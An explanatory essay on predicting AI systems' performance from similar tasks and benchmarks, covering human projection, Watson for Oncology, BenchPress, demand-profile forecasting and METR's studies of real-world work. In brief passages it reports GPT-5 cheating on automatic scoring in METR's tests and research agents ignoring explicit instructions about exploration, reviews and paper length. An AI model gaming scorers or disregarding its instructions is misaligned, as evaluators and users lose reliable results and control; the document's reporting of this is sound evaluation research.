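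They also prove a general version of their calculus example. If one model correctly answers every question that another answers correctly, and neither is always right or always wrong, then the better model gets a larger share of questions wrong under some pattern of human choices. The proof doesn't show how often people choose that way.

Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation for these judgements. We tend to think of a person as having a certain amount of ability in a subject, so one impressive success raises our expectations of everything else they do in it. People judge AI the same way and rank problems by how hard they are for humans, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection.

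Judging an AI by its performance on a similar task can lead to all-or-nothing decisions. Somebody who sees an AI beat people at one sort of problem concludes that it is more able than they are, and so expects it to beat them at another sort too. In one experiment with 60 choices, 73% of participants ended up with the best policy, using the AI only for the hard problems, when it appeared as a black box. Only 55% did so when it had a name and a humanlike manner.

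People can also underestimate a system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat and advice about baby food are both useless, but a human adviser might easily make the first mistake. They found pairs of real conversations in which parents rated the answers equally useless but considered one a more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expectant parents and the less reasonable ones to 454 others.

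Parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes lowered their opinion of the performance of the chatbot, Dewey, by 80% more than the other parents did. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. An archivist could make the same error by rejecting a model for one bizarre misreading of a word, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall than a model whose mistakes look human.

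All these experiments used models that are now obsolete, and people may have become better judges with practice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides newer evidence that people still carry impressions from one task to another. Its 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures. The assistant had fixed accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90% on these tasks, and participants saw the right answer after every trial. Someone who finished one task ten points more confident in the assistant started the next about three or four points more confident. An older study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

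Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The participants could not know how the assistant's accuracy on one task related to its accuracy on the next, and a modest carry-over is a reasonable guess about a single system. It would do little harm if people then learned quickly from results, but the participants revised their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

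The diagram experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* is more encouraging. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce people's reliance on the AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. Calculators are an extreme example, because they are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, and people don't find this confusing. Neither experiment repeats the comparison between strong and weak models, so the evidence for that result still comes only from models of 2023.

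Experts can also misjudge an AI system from its performance on similar tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models as stand-ins for people in behavioural research, warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks, as it would with a person. If the original scenario was in the training data, the match gives them little reason to expect that. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar.

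The archivist also can't settle the matter by asking the model whether it can read court records. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and that more capable models were not consistently better at judging this. Newer models may know their limits better, but the archivist would need test results to find out.

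### From Jeopardy! to cancer treatment

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The day after the last episode, IBM announced plans to adapt the technology for health care. It later sold Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended treatments for cancer patients.

The analogy was natural because a quiz clue and a description of a patient are both written in ordinary language, and both may require more knowledge than one person can hold. Watson searched a huge store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each one, and pressed the buzzer only if its confidence score was high enough. Doctors also compare several possibilities under uncertainty, and they can't keep up with everything that cancer researchers publish.

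Watson won at *Jeopardy!* partly because its engineers had thousands of old clues with known answers, which they used to work out how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The answers were also easy to find in text. In a sample of clues the engineers checked, about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, and the text of those articles often shared words with the clue.

Cancer treatment has no such answer key. No article gives the best treatment for a particular 65-year-old with lung cancer and a bleeding disorder, and even after treatment nobody knows how the patient would have done on a different drug. IBM therefore had doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York teach the system which treatments they would choose. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents showing that much of this training used invented patients, with 635 for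 lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer.

The documents also described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, the system suggested giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The hospital said the patient was hypothetical and that the recommendation came from testing.

Hospitals elsewhere compared Watson's advice with their own doctors' decisions. In Bengaluru, India, Watson's advice matched the doctors' decisions for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients, after the doctors had reconsidered the cases where the two differed. In Incheon, South Korea, the match was 49% for 656 colon cancer patients. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the doctors could have been wrong. But one would expect disagreement when a system that had learned the preferences of one New York hospital was advising doctors with different patients, drugs and insurance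 rules.

As an intermediate step, IBM's researchers had adapted Watson to questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for trainee doctors. This changed the subject from general knowledge to medicine, the obvious difference between *Jeopardy!* and a hospital. But it kept the feature Watson depended on, a large supply of questions with known answers. Good results on the quiz were therefore weak evidence about treatment decisions.

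Another IBM product, Watson for Genomics, had a task that kept more of that feature, because articles mention genes and drugs by name, much as they mention the answers to quiz clues. It searched the medical literature for treatments and trials that matched the mutations in a patient's tumour. In 323 of the 1,018 patients in a University of North Carolina study, it flagged potentially treatable mutations that a panel of experts had not identified.

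The analogy should not be blamed for everything that went wrong. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent more than $62 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it, but the auditors examined contracts and spending, and said they were not judging the science. Watson's technology is also no guide to the medical abilities of AI models in 2026. The case is still useful because the difference that mattered was visible in 2011. Anyone who wrote down why Watson won would have had to mention the answer key, and could then have asked where the answer key for cancer would come from.

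### Questions to answer in writing

An assessor who wants to rely on a similar task should answer these questions before seeing any results on the target:

1. Exactly which system and set-up produced the source result, and will the same ones do the work? If the vendor cut the newspaper pages into columns by hand, will anyone do the equivalent for court records?
2. What is the prediction? "At least 95% of surnames correct" can turn out to be wrong, whereas "good at old documents" hardly can.
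3. Why did the system succeed on the source task, and what evidence is there for this explanation apart from the score?
4. Which known differences could stop that explanation from applying to the target? For the archive, joined letters come first and abbreviations second.
5. What is still unknown about the target, and who could find out? The vendor may know whether the training data included court records, and the archive's own staff know how many clerks wrote them.
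6. Which other source tasks were available, and how did the system do on them? If nobody will say, the assessor should assume that the vendor picked the most flattering one.
7. Which errors would matter most, and could the source task have revealed them? A newspaper test with few surnames can't show how often the model invents one.
8. What result on a few target tasks would show that the analogy is wrong? The archivist might decide in advance to drop the newspaper argument if the model misreads the surnames in two of the first five random records.

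## Predicting results from measured relations between tests

Suppose the archivist no longer has to judge similarity by eye, because several archives have pooled their results for three older models, A, B and C, on printed newspapers, private letters and court records. The archivist wants to predict how two newer models, D and E, will do on the court records. These invented figures are the percentages of pages that each model transcribed acceptably:

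| Model | Newspapers | Letters | Court records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 85 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 88 | 56 | ? |
| E | 90 | 45 | ? |

Among the older models, every extra point on newspapers comes with two extra points on each kind of handwriting. D fits this pattern, scoring eight points above A on newspapers and 16 above A on letters. It should therefore also score 16 points above A on court records, which gives 66%. A single number for overall strength is enough to describe all four models.

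E's two scores, however, lead to different predictions for court records. Its newspaper score is the same as C's, which predicts 70%, but its letters score is only five points above A's, which predicts 55%. To describe E, we need a second number for how well it reads handwriting compared with print. The archivist may suspect that scores on court records follow scores on letters, but can't confirm it from the table, because A, B and C all have the same balance between print and handwriting. To find out which test the court records follow, the archivist would need results from an earlier model with E's weakness in handwriting.

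### Filling in a table of scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research apply this reasoning on a large scale with a method called BenchPress. Developers now publish scores on dozens of standard tests, or benchmarks, with each new model, and running them can cost thousands of dollars. The researchers wanted to know how many of these tests a developer could skip.

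They gathered scores published up to May 2026 in developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. They merged near-identical versions of the same model or test, because otherwise a score on one version would reveal the score on the other. They also dropped models and tests with too few scores. This left a table of 84 models and 133 tests with 2,604 scores, so more than three quarters of the cells were empty.

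A table has *rank 2* if two numbers per model and two per test are enough to reproduce every score in it. The real table comes close. When the researchers hid some scores and tried to recover them, their errors were smallest with two factors. With more, the method began to fit noise in the known scores. In blocks of the table with no gaps, ranging from 42 models on four tests to six models on 13 tests, two factors accounted for 91% to 98% of the variation between models. But two factors would explain a good part of the variation in blocks that small even if the scores were random, so the experiment with hidden scores is better evidence.

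The first factor is general capability. Scores on all 133 tests rise with it, much like the positive manifold that Spearman found in people. The second factor separates kinds of work, with long documents and programming towards one end and web research and competition mathematics towards the other. The old Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher on this factor than GPT-5.5, so it doesn't rank models by strength.

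BenchPress fills in the empty cells in five steps:

1. It converts each percentage score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{100-s}$. A rise from 90% to 95% then counts for 0.75 and a rise from 50% to 55% for only 0.20, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.
2. It rescales every test to the same average and spread.
3. It describes the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

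The first three terms are the overall average, the model's distance from it and the test's distance from it. The last two adjust for how well this model's strengths match this test, using two numbers for the model ($u$) and two for the test ($v$).

4. It starts with random values of $u$ and $v$. Holding the tests' numbers fixed, it finds the best numbers for the models, then holds those fixed and finds the best numbers for the tests, and so on until they settle. A penalty on large values discourages it from fitting noise.
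5. It converts the results back into ordinary scores.

With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points. Several other methods did about as well, including simple regressions, although those left some cells blank. The choice of method seems to matter much less than having the table. BenchPress also put 92% of pairs of models in the right order when their true scores on a test were at least five points apart, and 84% when near-ties were included.

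### How many scores a new model needs

An assessor usually wants a prediction for a model that has just come out. To simulate this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, roughly during 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

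These figures understate the method's error, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 published scores, about the average in the table, and ten are revealed, ten of the 30 errors are zero. The median error then falls between the fifth and sixth smallest of the other 20, so about three quarters of the real predictions would miss by more than the median of 2.6 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, the typical miss on tests still hidden would be about 9.6 points with one known score, 6.1 with five and 5.2 with ten. The understatement is smaller for models with more published scores. Most of the benefit of revealing scores probably comes from the first five.

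Under the same scoring rule, five well-chosen tests are enough to predict the rest of the table with a median error of 3.9 points. Those five include graduate-level science questions, competitive programming and visual puzzles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them using the same scores they then predicted, and they warn against treating the set as a permanent shortlist.

### Related tests need not look alike

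Zeng and Papailiopoulos deleted parts of the table to see which tests help predict a target test's scores. Predictions got worse when they removed every test whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target's. Removing the tests that someone judging by eye would expect to be the best guides, those on the same topic as the target, had no effect they could detect. Scores can also correlate closely across topics, as they do between SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, and competition mathematics.

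This shows that an assessor can still predict well without the obviously similar tests, but that losing the correlated ones makes predictions worse. It doesn't prove that topic is irrelevant, because all the tests share the general factor, so the others can still supply most of the same information when the mathematics tests are removed.

Predictions for a model also got worse when the researchers removed other models with almost the same pattern of scores, but removing the same developer's other models had no clear effect. Results from a competitor's model can therefore predict a new system's scores better than results from the developer's previous model.

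For the archivist, this means a test with no old documents might predict results on court records better than the newspaper test does, but finding out would take many models. With eight models, the minimum required for each test in the BenchPress table, an observed correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.36 to 0.97.

The archive's more basic problem is that no existing table includes its records. To add them, someone would have to test several models on them, which would take more work than testing only the model on offer. A group of archives could make the effort worthwhile by testing the same ten models on each of their collections. A new member could then test a few of those models on its own collection and predict how the others would score.

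Even for public tests, BenchPress predicts only the average score, so a prediction of 80% doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong. The published scores are also inconsistent. Different testing software can change a model's score on the same test by more than five points, which is as large as the typical prediction error. And BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike that of any model in the table, which is the archivist's difficulty with model E.

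### Predicting from names and descriptions

Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite 2025 work in which Park and colleagues used language models to predict a system's scores from written descriptions alone, without running the system.

Their own experiment gave the forecaster more information. They showed GPT-5.5 how five similar models had scored on a test and asked it to predict a sixth model's score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and tests, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. Its error rose to 4.7 when the names were hidden.

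GPT-5.5 may have used the names to reason about what each test requires, or it may have remembered published scores, which would contaminate the forecast. An archivist asking about an unpublished collection should not expect the model's memory to help, and would also have no scores from similar models to put in the prompt.

### When the new system is stronger than the old ones

Measured relations can also fail within a single test. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to predict a model's score on a whole test from its answers to 50 of the questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 tests, using full results from at least 84 models on each test.

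The simplest method is to pick 50 questions at random and take the average score. A method that seems better is to use the older models' full results to fit a regression that predicts the whole-test score from success on each of the 50 questions. When the researchers divided the models at random into old and new, the regression cut the error by an average of 37%. Choosing the questions carefully added little, since even searching 10,000 random selections for the best one brought the reduction to only 42%.

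They then fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and used them to predict the strongest 30%. This is closer to what happens when a developer releases its best model so far.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression after 10,000 searches | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
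| Prediction corrected by the new model's own answers | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. For stronger models, the regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Asking more questions barely reduced the error, which suggests that it came from a consistent bias rather than from chance in which questions were drawn.

A plausible reason for this is that weak models almost never solve the hardest questions, so their results contain little information about how those questions relate to the rest. This type of regression also pulls its estimates towards the scores of the models it was fitted to. If those scores were mostly around 40%, the estimate for a model that would actually score 90% will be too low.

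Only one method, which corrects its predictions with the new model's own answers, still beat the plain average, and its advantage with 50 questions was modest. Among similar models, the regression on 50 questions had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100 random questions. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a plain average of twice as many questions beats every other method even among similar models. The conclusion does hold for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50.

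BenchPress worked much better for new models, although it predicts across tests and the two studies aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that it had data on models released shortly before each target, whereas Zhang and colleagues left a gap between the models they learned from and the ones they predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos created a similar gap by predicting the newest third of their models from the oldest third, and their errors were larger than when they used the middle third. Past results are therefore a better guide to the next model in a steady sequence than to one far ahead of its predecessors, which is the kind assessors have most reason to want a forecast for.

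### Which model will fail

Predicting performance on one task from a similar task should work best when the two differ in only one known way. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) set up such a case in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, using school arithmetic problems in 15 languages. They wrote 100 problem templates in each language, keeping the reasoning and calculations the same across languages, and made 20 versions of each template by changing details such as numbers. Native speakers checked the translations and adapted the currencies and units.

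The researchers predicted the results in each language from those in the other 14. Their statistical model used the amount of text in each language on the web, how far its grammar is from English, the size of each AI model and whether it reasoned at length before answering. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and 6.0 points for a particular AI model's result in that language.

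Language features explained 92% of the differences in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to each pairing of model and language, which is what remains after accounting for the model's strength and the language's difficulty. Chance in which problems were chosen explains only a small part of the 6-point error, since a score based on 100 templates has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

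Some predictions were far off. Apertus-70B, whose training data has an unusually low share of English, solved 23% of the problems in English, against a prediction of 75% based on its size and the language. Several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted.

The predicted and actual scores for individual models had a correlation of 0.96, but much of that comes from the wide range of models, from very weak to fairly strong. The correlation doesn't show how well the method predicts differences among strong models, which a buyer choosing among them needs to know. Adding results on only ten templates in the new language reduced the prediction error for an individual model from 6.0 points to 4.2.

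An archive might likewise be able to predict how hard its records are for AI models in general, perhaps from how much similar handwriting is online with transcriptions, but it still wouldn't know whether the vendor's model was a model like Apertus.

### Rating what each task demands

The methods described so far predict averages, but the archivist also wants to know which pages the model will misread. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict success on single questions. They give each question a *demand profile*, a rating of how much of each ability it requires. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study that graded tasks by how hard people find them, but in the newer work he and his colleagues rate difficulty separately for each ability.

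Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. Another measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The last measures how much work the question involves, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they need no more mathematical ability. The researchers also record how hard the answer is to guess; multiple-choice answers are easier to guess.

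Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each step up means about a tenth as many people could answer correctly. The researchers have not yet calibrated this against people's actual results. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for modelling minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three examples. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 ratings. To check these, five members of the research team rated 50 sampled questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and met to settle large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the team's final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

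The ratings showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. One benchmark meant to test medical calculation mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long patient record. An assessor who used it to predict success on other medical calculations would be relying on the wrong similarity.

To profile a system, Zhou and colleagues run it on all the questions and look at one scale at a time. For level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they keep only the questions rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other, so that failures are less likely to come from some other demand. They calculate the success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The system's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it would succeed half the time.

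A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% right on a set of school arithmetic problems, where typical questions have demands of 2 and 1 on those scales. On a set of hard olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and 5, it got 13.3%. It also did slightly worse on graduate science questions than on an easier olympiad set, although the science questions required less reasoning. According to the profiles, this is because the science questions demand scientific knowledge.

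BenchPress's factors and the difficulties estimated with item response theory can change whenever somebody adds models or tests to the table. A profile on these scales, by contrast, depends only on the ratings and on one system's own results, so an assessor could profile a new kind of system without waiting for others like it.

### Predicting success on single tasks

The researchers trained a separate forecasting program for each of 15 language models. Each program learned from its model's past successes and failures how a question's ratings relate to the chance of a right answer. It can then use a new question's ratings alone to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

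The forecasts were scored by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would a forecast based only on the model's average score. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the wording of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. The program's predicted probabilities were also accurate on average, to within about four percentage points on new benchmarks.

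To see what 0.75 means in practice, suppose the archive had such a program and the model misread 10% of the pages. If the forecasts for correctly read and misread pages follow bell curves, a palaeographer who checked the 20% of pages with the lowest predicted chance of success would find about half of the misread ones. At 0.84, she would find nearly two thirds. If she picked the same number of pages at random, she would find a fifth. Using the forecasts would save a lot of work, but it would leave hundreds of bad transcriptions in the collection.

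The archive might not even do that well. The researchers' questions varied widely in difficulty: GPT-4o got 99% right on one benchmark and 27% on another. Part of the program's success probably comes from telling easy kinds of question from hard ones. Court records from one archive are much more alike, and a similarly narrow range weakened the link between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI. The scales also cover only text, so somebody would have to write new ones for faded ink and cramped handwriting.

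The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts worsened on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The decline was 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers suggest that the collection has too few very hard questions to make the best models fail. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, already got 84% right. Today's models would provide even fewer failures to learn from, unless somebody adds harder questions and extends the scales.

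### Matching profiles to jobs

If a system's abilities and a job's demands were measured on the same scales, an employer could compare them before trying the system out. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They use the same kind of rubric but their own list of 18 abilities, including planning, working memory and spatial reasoning.

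Two language models rated about 19,500 test questions on 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities because the raters didn't agree on them. They had to merge the other 16 into eight groups because demanding questions tend to need several abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell from a failure which one was missing. They then estimated profiles for six systems from Google and OpenAI.

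The job data came from a survey of 410 employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their role and the five abilities that mattered most for each activity, then divided 100 points among those abilities. Employees described their own work, which they know well, and didn't have to guess what an AI system can do.

The result is a suitability score, an average of the system's abilities weighted by their importance to the activity. It isn't a probability of success. The employees said how much each ability matters, but not how much of it the job requires, so a system can score highest of the six systems and still be unable to do the work. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

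The kind of average also matters. The method uses a geometric mean, which for two equally important abilities is the square root of the product of their levels. A system with ability levels of 16 and 1 scores 4, the same as a system with 4 and 4, but the first system could be useless for an activity that requires its weaker ability. The method has a setting that gives weak abilities more influence, but choosing it requires knowing how the job works.

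The six systems had similar profiles, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding and weakest in reasoning about objects and actions. Most of the work activities also drew on a common core of abilities, including planning, memory and language. Because the profiles and the activities' requirements varied so little, the scores may mostly rank the systems by overall strength. Prunty and colleagues checked their calculations on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they knew, and recovered the profiles well. However, the simulated systems followed the method's assumptions about how abilities combine, and the researchers leave testing whether real tasks do so to later work.

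## From test results to everyday work

People who say an AI system is ready for a job because it scores well on tests are arguing the same way as the archivist with the newspapers. The test is the source task and the job is the target. Most tests are much tidier than jobs because someone has to mark them. METR, for instance, designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. It warns that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

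METR estimated the effect of this tidiness when it introduced time horizons in 2025. Its researchers checked each task for 16 kinds of messiness, such as changing surroundings or irreversible mistakes, and gave it a point for each kind it had. Among tasks that took people equally long, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower. No task scored more than eight points, whereas writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. METR's tasks were therefore all tidier than much professional work, and the 8% figure may not hold for messier tasks.

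Researchers have since measured in more detail how everyday work differs from tests. The main differences are that work involves missing context, quality that no program can grade, unclear goals, slow feedback and other people.

### Missing context

METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new employee or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. To find out how much faster someone who already knows the project would be, METR gave outside contractors a few repair jobs from its own software. They took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take the regular maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore replace much less than two hours of a senior colleague's day.

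In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI with people who had plenty of context. In this METR trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

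The 95% interval ran from about 2% to 39% slower, so the true slowdown may have been small, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large speedup. One likely reason for the slowdown is missing context, since the models didn't know the projects' unwritten rules. Another is that the developers spent time reviewing suggestions, and they accepted fewer than half of them.

METR updated the trial in February 2026. With newer tools, developers from the original trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each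 task took.

### Quality that no program can grade

Automatic tests can check whether code produces the right output, but the people who maintain the software also care whether they can understand it later. In August 2025, METR compared these two standards using an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 tasks from projects in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of it ready to use. Code that worked often had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or untidy formatting.

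By the earlier calculation for runs of failures, zero out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 15%, which is still well below 38%. But zero understates how much of the work the agent had done. METR estimated that fixing the code that had passed would take a developer 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task.

METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers of several projects reviewed more recent agents' code that had passed SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, and would have rejected about half of it. They also rejected about a third of the human-written repairs that the projects had in fact accepted, and the estimate of one half is adjusted for this inconsistency. METR adds that the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments,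 as a human developer normally would.

A system can also exploit automatic scoring. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a score. An employer who lets a program approve an agent's work would need people to do the same.

The archive could easily make this mistake. Suppose a program compares two transcriptions with reference copies and finds that 98% of the letters match in each. The errors in one might be harmless spelling variants, while those in the other include the surnames of the plaintiff and the defendant. A visitor looking for an ancestor could use only the first, even though both have the same score.

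### Unclear goals and slow feedback

The most recent evidence on work without a clear goal comes from AI research, because developers want to know how much of their own work they can automate. METR has been adding such work to its assessments. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, but it also ran a test of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

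METR's November 2026 update compares the two kinds of work. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. On programming and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

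Newsroom America reports that METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR presumably set the bar below the quality of a design it would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. One common explanation for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can check the answer immediately.

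Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what good work is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The test kept only pairs on which the researchers were confident, which left 92. Even so, other human researchers were estimated to agree with these judgements only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the Wilson interval for Fable 5 runs from 50% to 69%, so it may have done little better than guessing.

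Feedback is also slow in much of this work, because testing a training method means training a model with it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents do AI research on their own, without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none came up with a fundamentally new method. Most human researchers don't either in a typical project, so I wouldn't conclude much from that.

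Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to set a more ordinary standard. They gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had the researchers who wrote the papers grade the agents' work. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the answers aren't in the training data, and the graders know the problem better than almost anyone.

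The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Within a day, the agents had dropped their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Two failures are too few to estimate a success rate, since they are compatible with any rate up to 78%. Authors may also be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But the account of how the agents failed is useful, because a test of short, well-defined tasks can't reveal that an agent gives up early on a hard question.

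### Different kinds of work for the same researchers

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI uses data from its own staff's everyday work to estimate how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate between August and mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

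That is a gap of 54 percentage points between two kinds of work at one company. By comparison, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose 23 points, from 23% to 46%, between March and October. So the kind of work can matter more than seven months of progress, although some of the gap may come from differences in task length.

The pattern also doesn't fit a simple division between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. Engineers can measure whether serving code is fast and correct, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgement. One possible explanation is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system, which would again make context the problem.

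Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March. If we fit METR's type of curve to the two October figures, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, agents complete tasks of about 2.2 hours half the time, a twelfth of the 27 hours METR found on checkable tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses more elaborate estimates and finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

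These ratios probably exaggerate how much worse the agents are at real work. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, METR's finding that contractors take five to 18 times as long could account for the whole twelvefold gap. Some of the tasks that researchers assign may also be impossible. If one in five were, even a perfect agent would succeed at no more than 80%, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. OpenAI's figures also count a task as a failure if the agent needed any help.

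### Other people

METR noted in January 2026 that its time-horizon tests had no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, although most projects that take people months require them to work together.

A medical trial shows how much this can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

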